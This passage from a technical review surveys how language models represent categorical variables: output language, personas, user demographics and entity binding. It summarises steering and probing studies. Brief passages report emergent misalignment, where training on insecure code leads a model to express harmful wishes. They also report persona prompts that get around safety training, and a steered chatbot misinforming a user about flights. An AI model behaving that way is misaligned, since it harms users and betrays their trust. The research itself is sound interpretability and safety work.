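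The low share shows that translating a particular text isn't equivalent to adding a fixed vector. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the dimensions for language and meaning overlap in trained models, whereas they would be orthogonal in an ideal solution. The low share doesn't show that the centroids are arranged irregularly or along a curve, because translation also changes the wording, in ways that differ from problem to problem.

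Punglia and colleagues then removed the ten-dimensional subspace and trained new linear probes on what remained. These probes still identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time. This is surprising at first, because a logistic-regression probe should fail once all the languages have the same mean. The probe's loss is convex, so the average loss over a language's examples is at least as large as the loss at their mean. If the means coincide, no choice of weights gives a lower loss than a constant guess.

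This is because the subspace came from competition problems and the probes came from school problems. The centroids for the school problems must still have differed after the subspace was removed, so the shift that represents a language depends partly on the kind of text. Language centroids measured on one collection may therefore not hold exactly for another.

The subspace affects the output. In Qwen2.5 7B, weakening it in the middle layers raised accuracy from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 99.8 to 80.6 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 percent. Removing only one dimension in the middle layers raised that share slightly, to 64.2 percent.

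### Steering the output language

Most steering studies calculate their vectors from input text and test whether they change the language of the output. When such a vector works, the model's representations of input language and output language must share some of their geometry.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares steering methods on 70 questions in 32 languages. The model has to answer in a given target language, whatever the language of the question. The score combines how often the model answers in the target language with how relevant its answers are, and is low if either is low.

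| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Probe weights | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 42.3 | not tested |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 15.1 | 7.1 |

The difference in means did best in Llama, while a plain instruction did best in Aya. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that probes and discriminant analysis did poorly because they overfit. The choice of contrast may also matter, since the difference in means subtracts the mean for the language of the question, whereas the other two methods compare the target language with all others together. Probe weights and discriminant vectors are also designed to measure activations, and Yao and colleagues warn against using such vectors to shift them. Discriminant analysis gives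 less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, even if the languages differ along them.

The score for principal components is weak evidence about whether language has an axis. *CLaS-Bench* calculated the components from one language at a time, so they describe how Dutch texts differ from each other, not how Dutch differs from German. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) calculated components from two languages together and chose the one that best separated them. In Qwen 3.5 2B, pushing activations along this axis made 99.4 percent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random push of the same size.

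That push was five times the average distance between English and Chinese along the axis, so the activations ended up far beyond the Chinese centroid, but the model still wrote Chinese. We'd expect this if the choice depends on linear scores, because moving further in the same direction keeps increasing the score for Chinese over English. However, strong pushes in late layers often led to repetitive or broken text. Across the seven models Srivastav tested, steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it.

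Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, calculated a mean activation v for each language from parallel texts. They then subtracted the average over all languages, c, to remove the content that the texts share. To change the language, they added the vector for the target and subtracted the one for the source. In this case, the shared content cancels anyway:

(v_target − c) − (v_source − c) = v_target − v_source

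The method is therefore a difference in means, applied at every layer. It worked well on questions that asked for an answer in another language. Llama 3.1 8B answered in the requested language 33.1 percent of the time without steering and 93.7 percent with it. The rate rose from 58.0 to 88.1 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 35.7 to 76.1 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The models also gave more correct answers in the requested language. A more complex, trained version of the method brought only limited gains, scoring 7 points higher for Gemma and 3 for Qwen but 2 points lower for Llama.

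The weak control that Marinov and colleagues had over generated text is poor evidence against a flat geometry. They tried only a small range of layers and steering strengths, and other researchers have steered text reliably with similar vectors inside the network.

Sparse autoencoders may do badly because of their training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on text in 21 languages with otherwise identical ones trained only on English. The multilingual autoencoders steered Gemma 2 9B better on every measure, but the gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller and less consistent. In LLaMA-Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama, the languages were less distinct than in the original activations.

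### When the model settles on a language

Translation lets researchers study the output language separately from the content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used pairs of translation prompts that had the same content and, in many pairs, different target languages. They copied the activation at the last token of one prompt into the other, one layer at a time, and checked how the output changed. For comparison, they also copied in the activation from a prompt with an unrelated sentence, copied in an average activation over many prompts, and added the difference between the two prompts' means.

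In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations between prompts had almost no effect before layer 15. From about layer 16, activations from prompts that asked for English switched most outputs to English. Activations from unrelated sentences worked equally well, as did the difference in means, so a single direction is enough for this switch. From layer 17, the content of the copied sentence also mattered. An activation for the same sentence improved the translation, while one for a different sentence made it worse. Most other target languages took effect only at layers 22 to 24. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, although the steps were less distinct in Llama.

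Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start with English as a default and choose the final language later. The experiment may show only how long the model can still correct the copied activation. The original prompt still specifies its own target language, and later layers can use that information to undo the change.

Copying rarely switched the output between closely related languages. At most 12 percent of outputs switched between Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) and Swedish, and 8 percent between Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 42 to 44 percent between Khmer and Hindi or Chinese. Shared words could explain part of this. The intervention changes only the last position of the prompt, which mainly determines the first word of the answer. If that word exists in both languages, as "det" does in Nynorsk and Swedish, the model can continue in either one.

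Changing selected sparse autoencoder features didn't produce either kind of switch. Around layers 15 and 16, the 50 most relevant features covered only about half of the direction that switches the output to English. For closely related languages, 50 features covered more than 90 percent of the direction, but changing features still had no effect. Copying the whole activation hardly worked for these pairs either, so the failure for these pairs isn't specific to autoencoders.

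The choice of language can depend on a small part of the network. In a model that answers questions about images, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies a few attention heads that add information about the answer's language. Replacing the output of these heads with their average output for another language made the model answer in that language in 77 percent of cases on one task and 85 percent on another.

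### Where related languages interfere

Linear steering can switch a model between many pairs of distant languages, but closely related languages cause problems that depend on the method and the model. On *CLaS-Bench*, difference-in-means vectors made Aya answer in Swedish 95 percent of the time, but in Danish only 69 percent and in Norwegian 70 percent. The rates were 97 percent for Czech and 61 percent for Slovak. A simple instruction reached 99.5 percent for both Danish and Norwegian, so the language-identification software doesn't explain their low rates. In Llama, the vectors worked more than 90 percent of the time for both languages, but steering with language-specific neurons worked only 38 percent of the time for Danish and 57 percent for Norwegian.

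A flat geometry can explain difficulty with related languages. If a model selects the language with the nearest centroid, Danish's lead over another language at the Danish centroid is half the squared distance between their centroids. If Danish is half as far from Norwegian as from English, its lead over Norwegian is only a quarter of its lead over English, so a small error in the steering vector could produce Norwegian. Rare languages can fail for other reasons. The same vectors scored only 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese in Llama, probably because the model is weaker in these languages.

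Several studies confirm that related languages have similar representations. *CLaS-Bench* found that the steering vectors for Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages cluster by family. In all three models that Sterz and colleagues examined, Spanish and Portuguese had the most similar vectors. The neighbours of more distant languages varied more between models. In Llama, Chinese was close to Japanese, with which it shares characters, but in Qwen it was close to Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Tezuka and Inoue found that the neurons for moving into a language overlap more between similar languages. Dutch and Italian shared about 675 of their top 1,000 neurons, while Dutch and Japanese shared about 375.

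The languages are far from a regular simplex. If 21 language vectors were equally long and equally spaced, each of the 20 dimensions would account for 5 percent of their variance. At the layers that *Multilingual Steering by Design* recommends for steering, a single dimension accounts for about half.

The overlap can be useful. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors from English to one language also improve a model's accuracy on tasks in related languages. But a vector that works for several languages is poorly suited to choosing between them. If a vector from English to Danish gives Danish too small a lead over Norwegian, an engineer could also add a vector from Norwegian to Danish to increase that lead.

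Evidence from speech models supports focusing on the line between two languages' centroids. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 languages, whose centroids span 15 dimensions. Shifting activations from one language towards another made the models worse at sounds that the two languages don't share. Shifting them along the line between the two centroids did 97 percent as much damage as shifting them in all 15 dimensions.

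## Personas

Personas may not be mutually exclusive. A sentence in Dutch is not also in German, but a model can play a pirate who teaches chemistry. We need to know whether persona is a categorical variable before asking what shape personas form in activation space.

A model might play exactly one character at a time. Each character would then have its own cluster of activations, with little in between. Each new character could add a dimension, so 275 characters could span up to 274 dimensions. Alternatively, the model might blend characters. Activations would then also fill the space between the clusters, and a point halfway between the pirate and the teacher would produce a mix of both. Or characters might be combinations of traits, such as warmth and formality. The number of dimensions would then depend on the number of traits, and new characters would soon stop adding dimensions.

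### Whether personas exclude each other

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The paper attributes this to the fact that insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a competent, ethical one.

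If this is right, activations could blend even if characters are mutually exclusive, because the model could be uncertain which character it is playing. An activation halfway between "helpful" and "malicious" could represent a mildly malicious character, or an even chance of a helpful character and a fully malicious one. Activations alone can't distinguish these cases, but repeated sampling might. A mildly malicious character should give mildly malicious answers throughout, while an uncertain model should give some helpful answers and some fully malicious ones.

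In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for overlap between characters. They compared the default Assistant in Gemma 3 4B with four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories written by the model. Features that produce typical Assistant behaviour, such as offering help, were active on average in 82 percent of Assistant samples and 57 percent of persona samples, but almost never in stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the Assistant and for each persona.

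Another feature was closer to binary. It was active in 8 percent of Assistant samples and 91 to 100 percent of persona samples, with similar strength whenever it was on. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant attempting a role. These results suggest that the model represents a persona by combining a roughly yes/no variable for being in character with traits that several characters share.

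The contrast with stories is less certain. Every Assistant and persona prompt contained a message from a user, often an emotional one, while the story prompts only asked for a story about an emotional character. The feature for validating emotions may therefore respond to the user's message. Danilov and colleagues also discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, which would remove any features the Assistant shares with both personas and story characters.

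### Role vectors and persona space

The largest set of measurements comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it.

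They then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of a role's answers, separately for full and partial role-play, and kept only averages based on at least ten answers. One role could therefore yield two role vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total. After subtracting the mean, they counted the principal components needed to explain 70 percent of the variance. The last column below shows how many a regular simplex with one corner per role vector would need.

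| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% | Components if equally spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 313 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 264 |

The roles are far from equally spaced. This is evidence against each role having its own orthogonal direction of equal length, and it is what we would expect if the roles were built from a modest number of shared traits. But the other 30 percent of the variance could still include a small separate direction for each role. The roles would then still be corners of a very flat simplex, and a single threshold could still pick out each one if its activations were clustered tightly enough.

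Smaller sets of personas also overlap. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports that eight persona vectors have an effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they span, of 1.85 to 3.74. Eight orthogonal vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 8. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a version of Qwen3 represented persona prompts with fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code, especially near the output.

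In the data from Lu and colleagues, the first component has roles such as "bard" and "ghost" at one end and "evaluator" and "consultant" at the other. The default Assistant lies within 3 percent of the component's range from the "evaluator" end, but well inside the range on each of the next nine components. The roles fall in a very similar order on the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

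The method may have strengthened this component by including both a full and a partial vector for some roles. The two differ mainly in whether the model still identifies as an AI, so using both adds variation between the Assistant and other characters. But repeating the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles gave a similar first component, with "calm" and "methodical" at the Assistant's end.

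### Interventions along the Assistant Axis

For their interventions, Lu and colleagues used a difference-in-means vector called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the full role vectors. It points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When told to be a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally gave its own name. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Under the same steering, Qwen mostly invented humans, Gemma more often invented nonhuman characters, and Llama produced both about equally often. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma mystical and theatrical. A single vector away from the Assistant points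 towards the average of hundreds of roles, so it doesn't specify which character replaces the Assistant.

Reading the axis has the same limitation. A threshold can separate the Assistant from most other roles because the Assistant lies near an edge, but it can't identify which role has taken over. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, yet only the demon role made harmful answers much more common. Across all roles, position on the axis in one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next.

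Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler method, activation capping, which changes an activation h only if its component along the axis v falls below a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length one, τ is 3 and the component is 1, the formula adds 2v, which raises the component to 3. If the component is 5, the formula changes nothing. Capping in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

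Capping works as a safeguard because it only has to keep the model near one known persona. It doesn't require the other personas to be arranged in any particular way, so its success is weak evidence about how they are arranged. Lu and colleagues consider the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed".

### Regions or a continuum

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, read these results as evidence for a low-dimensional persona space, in which a model's position along a few directions specifies its general character. They call the evidence promising but limited because it comes from one study of three open models.

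They also propose that the space contains a few stable regions, which they call basins of attraction. Their candidates are the Assistant, an "evil" persona that appears after training on harmful examples, and a persona that claims to be conscious. Roles such as Charles Darwin would be shallower and sit on top of one of these personas. On this view, persona could be a categorical variable with perhaps three values, while roles vary more or less continuously.

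In one experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the stored activations of its earlier replies towards the Assistant persona by about 15 percent, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the shift and a "language model" with it. A model's attention to its own earlier replies helps maintain its persona, so a persona could persist once it has appeared.

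But a persona can persist without occupying a separate region. In Beckmann and Butlin's main example conversation, the model drifts steadily away from the Assistant over many turns, as it could on a continuum. Lu and colleagues also found that the latest user message alone predicts much of the model's position on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. This suggests the model can move easily along the axis, although the user's messages also depend on the conversation so far. Better evidence for separate regions would be a gap between them where few individual replies fall, even when prompts vary gradually from one persona to the other.

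### The case for a curved surface

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that personas lie on a curved surface. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B about 2,000 persona descriptions, including 500 literary characters, and asked each persona 40 questions. They recorded the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona, and averaged the differences to get one point per persona.

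Xu and colleagues estimated that the surface has between 15 and 23 dimensions. This estimate counts the directions in which personas vary around a given point, while the 4 to 19 principal components found by Lu and colleagues measure the flat space that contains all the points. A circle has one dimension in the first sense and two in the second. Xu and colleagues needed 200 to 500 principal components to keep 99 percent of the variance. Curvature could explain why this is so much larger than 23, but so could noise spread over many dimensions.

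Their main test was whether distances between activations predict similarities in behaviour. They assembled 10,000 triplets, each with one persona, a second that behaves similarly, and a third that behaves differently. A distance measure is correct if it places the similar persona closer, so guessing would give 50 percent. For Llama, the results were:

| Distance | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
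| Straight line | Ordinary distance | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | Rescales directions by their overall variance | 64.3% |
| Isomap | Follows paths through neighbouring personas | 65.8% |
| Geodesic | Follows such paths, with rescaling around each persona | 68.2% |

A geodesic is the shortest path that stays on a surface, like a flight route over the Earth. To approximate one, Xu and colleagues linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and looked for the shortest chain of links. Steps count as shorter in directions in which nearby personas vary more.

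The same measures ranked best and worst of these four in all three models, and also when the comparison used only multiple-choice answers. Even the best measure got almost a third of the triplets wrong, although the similar persona in each triplet came from the closest 5 percent in behaviour and the different one from the farthest 20 percent.

### How much of the gain is curvature

Geodesic distance gains 6.1 points over straight-line distance. Rescaling alone (Mahalanobis) gains 2.2 points and paths alone (Isomap) gain 3.7, which add up to 5.9. By this estimate, paths account for about 60 percent of the improvement.

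In a second comparison, the paths account for less of the gain. When Xu and colleagues kept their method but treated all directions equally, it scored 63.8 percent, only 1.7 points above the straight line. Local rescaling adds the other 4.4 points, so the paths contribute 28 percent of the total gain. Unequal scaling clearly matters, but the data don't determine how much of the gain it explains.

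Even the gain from paths need not come from curvature. Paths between data points can be longer than straight lines even when the data is flat, because in many dimensions hardly any points lie near the line between two others. In a flat, round cloud of 2,000 normally distributed points in 20 dimensions, with each point linked to its nearest 100, the shortest path between two typical points is about 1.4 times as long as the straight line, by a rough calculation. Xu and colleagues treat a ratio above 1.2 as a sign that their method will help, and about 60 percent of persona pairs exceed it. The real cloud isn't round and their links are rescaled, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a high ratio by itself doesn't establish curvature.

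They also report that the gain was 11.7 points for the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios and only 1.4 points for the quarter with the lowest. This shows that the paths contain useful information where they differ from straight lines. However, two distance measures that nearly agree can't differ much in accuracy, so we'd expect the same pattern on a flat surface.

The direct measure of curvature compares the neighbourhoods of linked personas. It was positive for professions such as teachers and doctors, which form dense groups, and negative for fictional characters, which are more isolated. The difference remained among personas with similar numbers of close neighbours, so density alone doesn't explain it. But on a network of links, tightly connected groups tend to have positive curvature even if the underlying space is flat. Running the same analysis on random points with the personas'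 covariance would be a fairer baseline, like the one earlier work used for clusters of word vectors.

### Steering between two personas

Xu and colleagues also used the paths for steering, much as others have steered models through the days of the week along a circle. In one example, they moved a model from the persona of a conflict-averse paediatrician to that of a confrontational trial lawyer and asked how it would respond to public criticism from a colleague. Halfway along the straight line, the model's answer was that it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". Halfway along the geodesic, its answer was that it would calmly acknowledge the valid points and arrange a meeting to present its evidence.

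Coherence here is the similarity between a persona's replies over 20 turns. For the pairs with the highest ratios, coherence was lowest halfway between the two personas, at 0.43 on the straight line and 0.66 on the geodesic. In Llama, the average over all the intermediate points for these pairs was 0.58 on the straight line and 0.72 on the geodesic. For the pairs with the lowest ratios, the two methods were almost equal in Llama, at 0.68 and 0.70. Human raters also found the geodesic dialogues more natural, giving them an average of 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the straight-line dialogues.

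Vector length can't explain most of the difference. The midpoint between two vectors may be shorter than either of them, which would weaken the steering, but rotating one vector into the other, a standard way to avoid this problem, raised Llama's average only from 0.58 to 0.60.

A more likely explanation is that the geodesic passes close to real personas. Following the chain of neighbours without smoothing it into a curve gave a coherence of 0.67 in Llama, about two thirds of the improvement, and did as well as the smooth path in Mistral. For example, the path from a timid doctor to an aggressive lawyer may pass near a diplomatic manager, whose activations the model already handles well. Such a chain would also work if personas were separate clusters with no surface connecting them. The results are good evidence against mixing distant personas in a straight line, but they don't show that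 the space between neighbouring personas is continuous.

### What averaging hides

Averaging over many answers can make separate characters look like a continuum. Suppose a model fully plays a pirate on 30 of 40 questions and answers as the Assistant on the other 10. Its average lies three quarters of the way from the Assistant to the pirate, although no single answer does. If the model adopts some personas more often than others, their averages will spread out between the two clusters even when every answer belongs to one cluster or the other. A model that played a blend of three quarters pirate and one quarter Assistant in every answer would give the same average as the one in the example.

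Lu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by separating full from partial role-play. Xu and colleagues do not describe such a filter, but they acknowledge that a single average per persona hides variation between contexts. Averaging 40 answers also shrinks independent variation by a factor of about six, so personas that look well separated as averages may overlap heavily in the individual answers a monitor has to work with. In the ordinary conversations with the Assistant that Lu and colleagues studied, the components of persona space explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations.

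Plotting individual answers on a scale between two personas would test whether the personas are mutually exclusive. If they are, changing the prompt should change the relative sizes of two clusters, whereas if they blend, it should move a single cluster.

### Removing a persona with linear projections

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, took a different approach and looked for everything that a linear probe can detect about one persona. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B mathematics problems with and without a persona instruction, and averaged the activations over all the input tokens. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart and removed the direction w that it used:

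P = I − wwᵀ / |w|²

Multiplying an activation by P sets its component along w, the probe's direction, to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A new probe was then trained on what remained and its direction was removed too. These steps were repeated until a new probe did no better than guessing. The removed directions span the persona subspace, which in layer 20 had 18 to 23 dimensions in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

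A persona may not need that many dimensions. Each comparison has only two conditions, whose averages differ along a single line. Removing that line would make the averages equal, so a logistic-regression probe would no longer work on the same examples. A trained probe's direction usually differs from that line, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of the difference for the next probe to find.

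The six personas also differ from the characters in the other studies. They are instructions to use emoji, write in capital letters, respond in Chinese, respond like an Indian assistant, refuse to answer, or be frustrated. Several can apply at once, so each is a separate yes/no variable, and the results can't show how mutually exclusive characters are arranged.

To change a persona's strength, Malik and ElSherief multiplied the part of the activation inside the subspace by a number β. A value of 2 doubles it, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this scaling has a larger effect when the persona is already strongly present. In Llama, scaling could reduce emoji use by 54 percent or increase it by 71 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent for a difference-in-means vector. For refusals, the difference-in-means vector worked better, with a reduction of 22 percent compared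 with 4 percent for scaling.

After linear removal of the persona, linear probes in Llama identified it only 49 to 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But linear removal does not erase the persona, because nonlinear probes could still identify it. One type was right 73 to 79 percent of the time, and a small neural network 63 to 77 percent.

This remaining information doesn't have to lie on a curved surface. Two groups of activations can have the same average but different spreads, a difference that only a nonlinear probe can detect. The probes may also have detected the wording of the instruction, since each persona had one fixed sentence and the average included its tokens. When Malik and ElSherief used a small neural network instead of linear probes to find the subspace, they could control most personas about as well as before, but could strengthen the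 Chinese persona about 50 percent more.

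## Users and speakers

A chatbot may need to track its user's age group or level of education. In a group chat, it also needs to track who is speaking, for example whether Ann or Ben asked for the last change to a shared document. These are all categorical variables. Age groups are the same in every conversation, so a model can learn a representation for each one during training. Ann and Ben may appear only in one conversation, so the model has to create a slot for each of them from the context, and the same slot may hold someone else in another conversation. Speakers therefore need not have permanent directions, and the number of values, K, can grow as people join.

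### Reading the user's age and education

The best-known probes for kinds of user come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They probed Llama-2-Chat-13B for four user attributes: age (four groups), gender (male and female), education (three levels) and socioeconomic status (three levels). They had no real conversations with these labels, so they generated 13,900 by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned attribute.

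They trained two kinds of one-vs-rest probe. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activation at its final token. For the control probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's own message. On held-out conversations, the reading probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96.

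To steer the model, they added a probe's weight vector to the activations in ten layers. GPT-4 then had to match two answers to the same question with the attributes they had been steered towards, such as "older adult" and "adolescent". It succeeded on about 117 of 120 pairs with the control probes and 105 with the reading probes. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed there were no direct flights after being steered towards low socioeconomic status.

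The steering results don't show how the values are arranged, because the tests compared only two contrasting values of each attribute, such as high and low socioeconomic status. The results would be the same whether the three levels lie in a row or form a triangle.

Accuracy generally increased with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But each probe reads the activation at a single position, and attention needs several layers to bring information there from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the activation contained only a summary of the user's wording.

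### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of this accuracy the wording alone can explain. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier reaches using simple features of the input, without the language model. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. A probe's headroom score is the share of this gap that it covers:

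headroom score = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features. The score can be negative, because a network may lose information that was in its input.

Garg estimated the floor by training classifiers on weighted counts of words, word pairs and short character strings in the conversations that Chen and colleagues released. The ceiling can't be estimated here, so Garg set it to 1.

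| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Headroom score, reading | Headroom score, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the 95 percent confidence interval of the floor, and every control probe's accuracy is below the floor. The headroom scores are unstable because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. For gender, the probe's advantage of two percentage points is about ten of the 480 test conversations, yet it produces a score of 0.27. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw accuracies.

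The user's messages alone gave a floor of 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what the role-played users write. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, the floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversation. For gender, the simpler explanation is probably that Llama-2-Chat's conversations reveal it less clearly, since a classifier both trained and tested on them reached only 0.77.

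Garg's result leaves open whether the model represents its user, because the role-players wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute, and high accuracy is therefore possible with or without a user model. The steering results are also unaffected, since they don't depend on how accurate the probes are. But the probes are even weaker evidence about geometry than they seemed. The best text classifier was linear for every attribute, so a linear rule can largely separate the groups by their word counts alone, without any processing by the network.

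### Inferences that go beyond the words

A harder test is to train a probe on one kind of cue and apply it to another. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) did this in *Reading Between the Prompts* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They objected that the dashboard conversations reveal the user mostly through stereotypes, and trained their probes on plain introductions, such as a user saying they are 16. The probes had an extra "no information" class for introductions that revealed nothing.

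The simulated users then talked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When they had not said who they were, stereotypical topics led the models to infer a group, especially for gender and race. For some groups this happened even after the user had stated a different identity. A classifier trained on the words of the introductions could not have learned from them that people associate clothing design with women, so these results are better evidence that the models infer something about the user. However, these probes also read the activation after an inserted sentence about the user's attribute, so the models may make the inference only when that sentence prompts it.

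If a man talks about clothing design and a probe classifies him as female, the probe may be correctly reading the model's mistaken belief. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes who the user is from who the model believes the user to be. Its method compresses the model's beliefs about a user into a short vector. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. This shows that a few dimensions can carry the belief, but it doesn't show how the belief's values are arranged in those dimensions.

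Outside role-play, the model may often have little evidence of a user's demographics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the large model Kimi K2.6 guessed users' demographics from conversations. Its F1 scores were 50.5 for age and 33.0 for education, below the 52.8 and 59.7 achieved by always guessing the most common group. For gender it scored 58.6, above the baseline of 49.8. If a model represents its uncertainty as a point in a simplex, the points for most such users should lie well inside it, and the average activation for each group would be a poor estimate of the corners.

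### How a model ties facts to people

After reading that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. This is known as binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do it by adding matching tags to the activations:

activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name tag 1

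activation at "France" = vector for France + country tag 1

Bob and Thailand get the tags numbered 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on France and Thailand. Accuracy in LLaMA 30B fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, as expected if the model now links Alice to Bangkok. Swapping the name tags had the same effect, and swapping both kinds restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

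When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with other combinations of tag vectors, the model could still answer as long as the two tags were far enough apart, so the tags don't have fixed positions like the corners of a simplex. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell towards 50 percent. The tags also carried over between tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on a three-person version of the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the capitals task's own tags and about 31 percent for random ones. A direction for "the first person mentioned" may therefore be reusable, but it doesn't represent Alice in particular. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

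### Order, names and pointers

With more people, tags based on order become unreliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what one of the people loves. They then replaced the activation at the last token with one from a second prompt, where the question was about Ann, who came second and loved pie. The model's answer to the original prompt reveals what the copied activation contained:

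- "Jam" means that it contained a position, the second in the list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.

All three mechanisms contributed to the answers. In lists of 20, position was the main mechanism near the beginning and end but explained only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle, where the model often chose a neighbour of the right entry. For Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining all three mechanisms predicted answer distributions with an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every answer the same probability.

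Confusion between neighbouring slots suggests that they lie in order. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that state several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the facts formed a rough grid, with the order of people along one direction and the order of relations along the other. Moving a fact's activation across the grid changed which question it answered.

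A one-vs-rest probe for "the second of three people" would fail within the plane of the grid, as it does for the middle of any row, but a multiclass probe would work. The positions may be easier to separate in the full activations, because Dai and colleagues found the plane by fitting numbered positions, and such a fit can put even the corners of a simplex in a row. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports separate subspaces for names and order inside the attention mechanism, and the one for names has more dimensions.

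### Slots in a conversation

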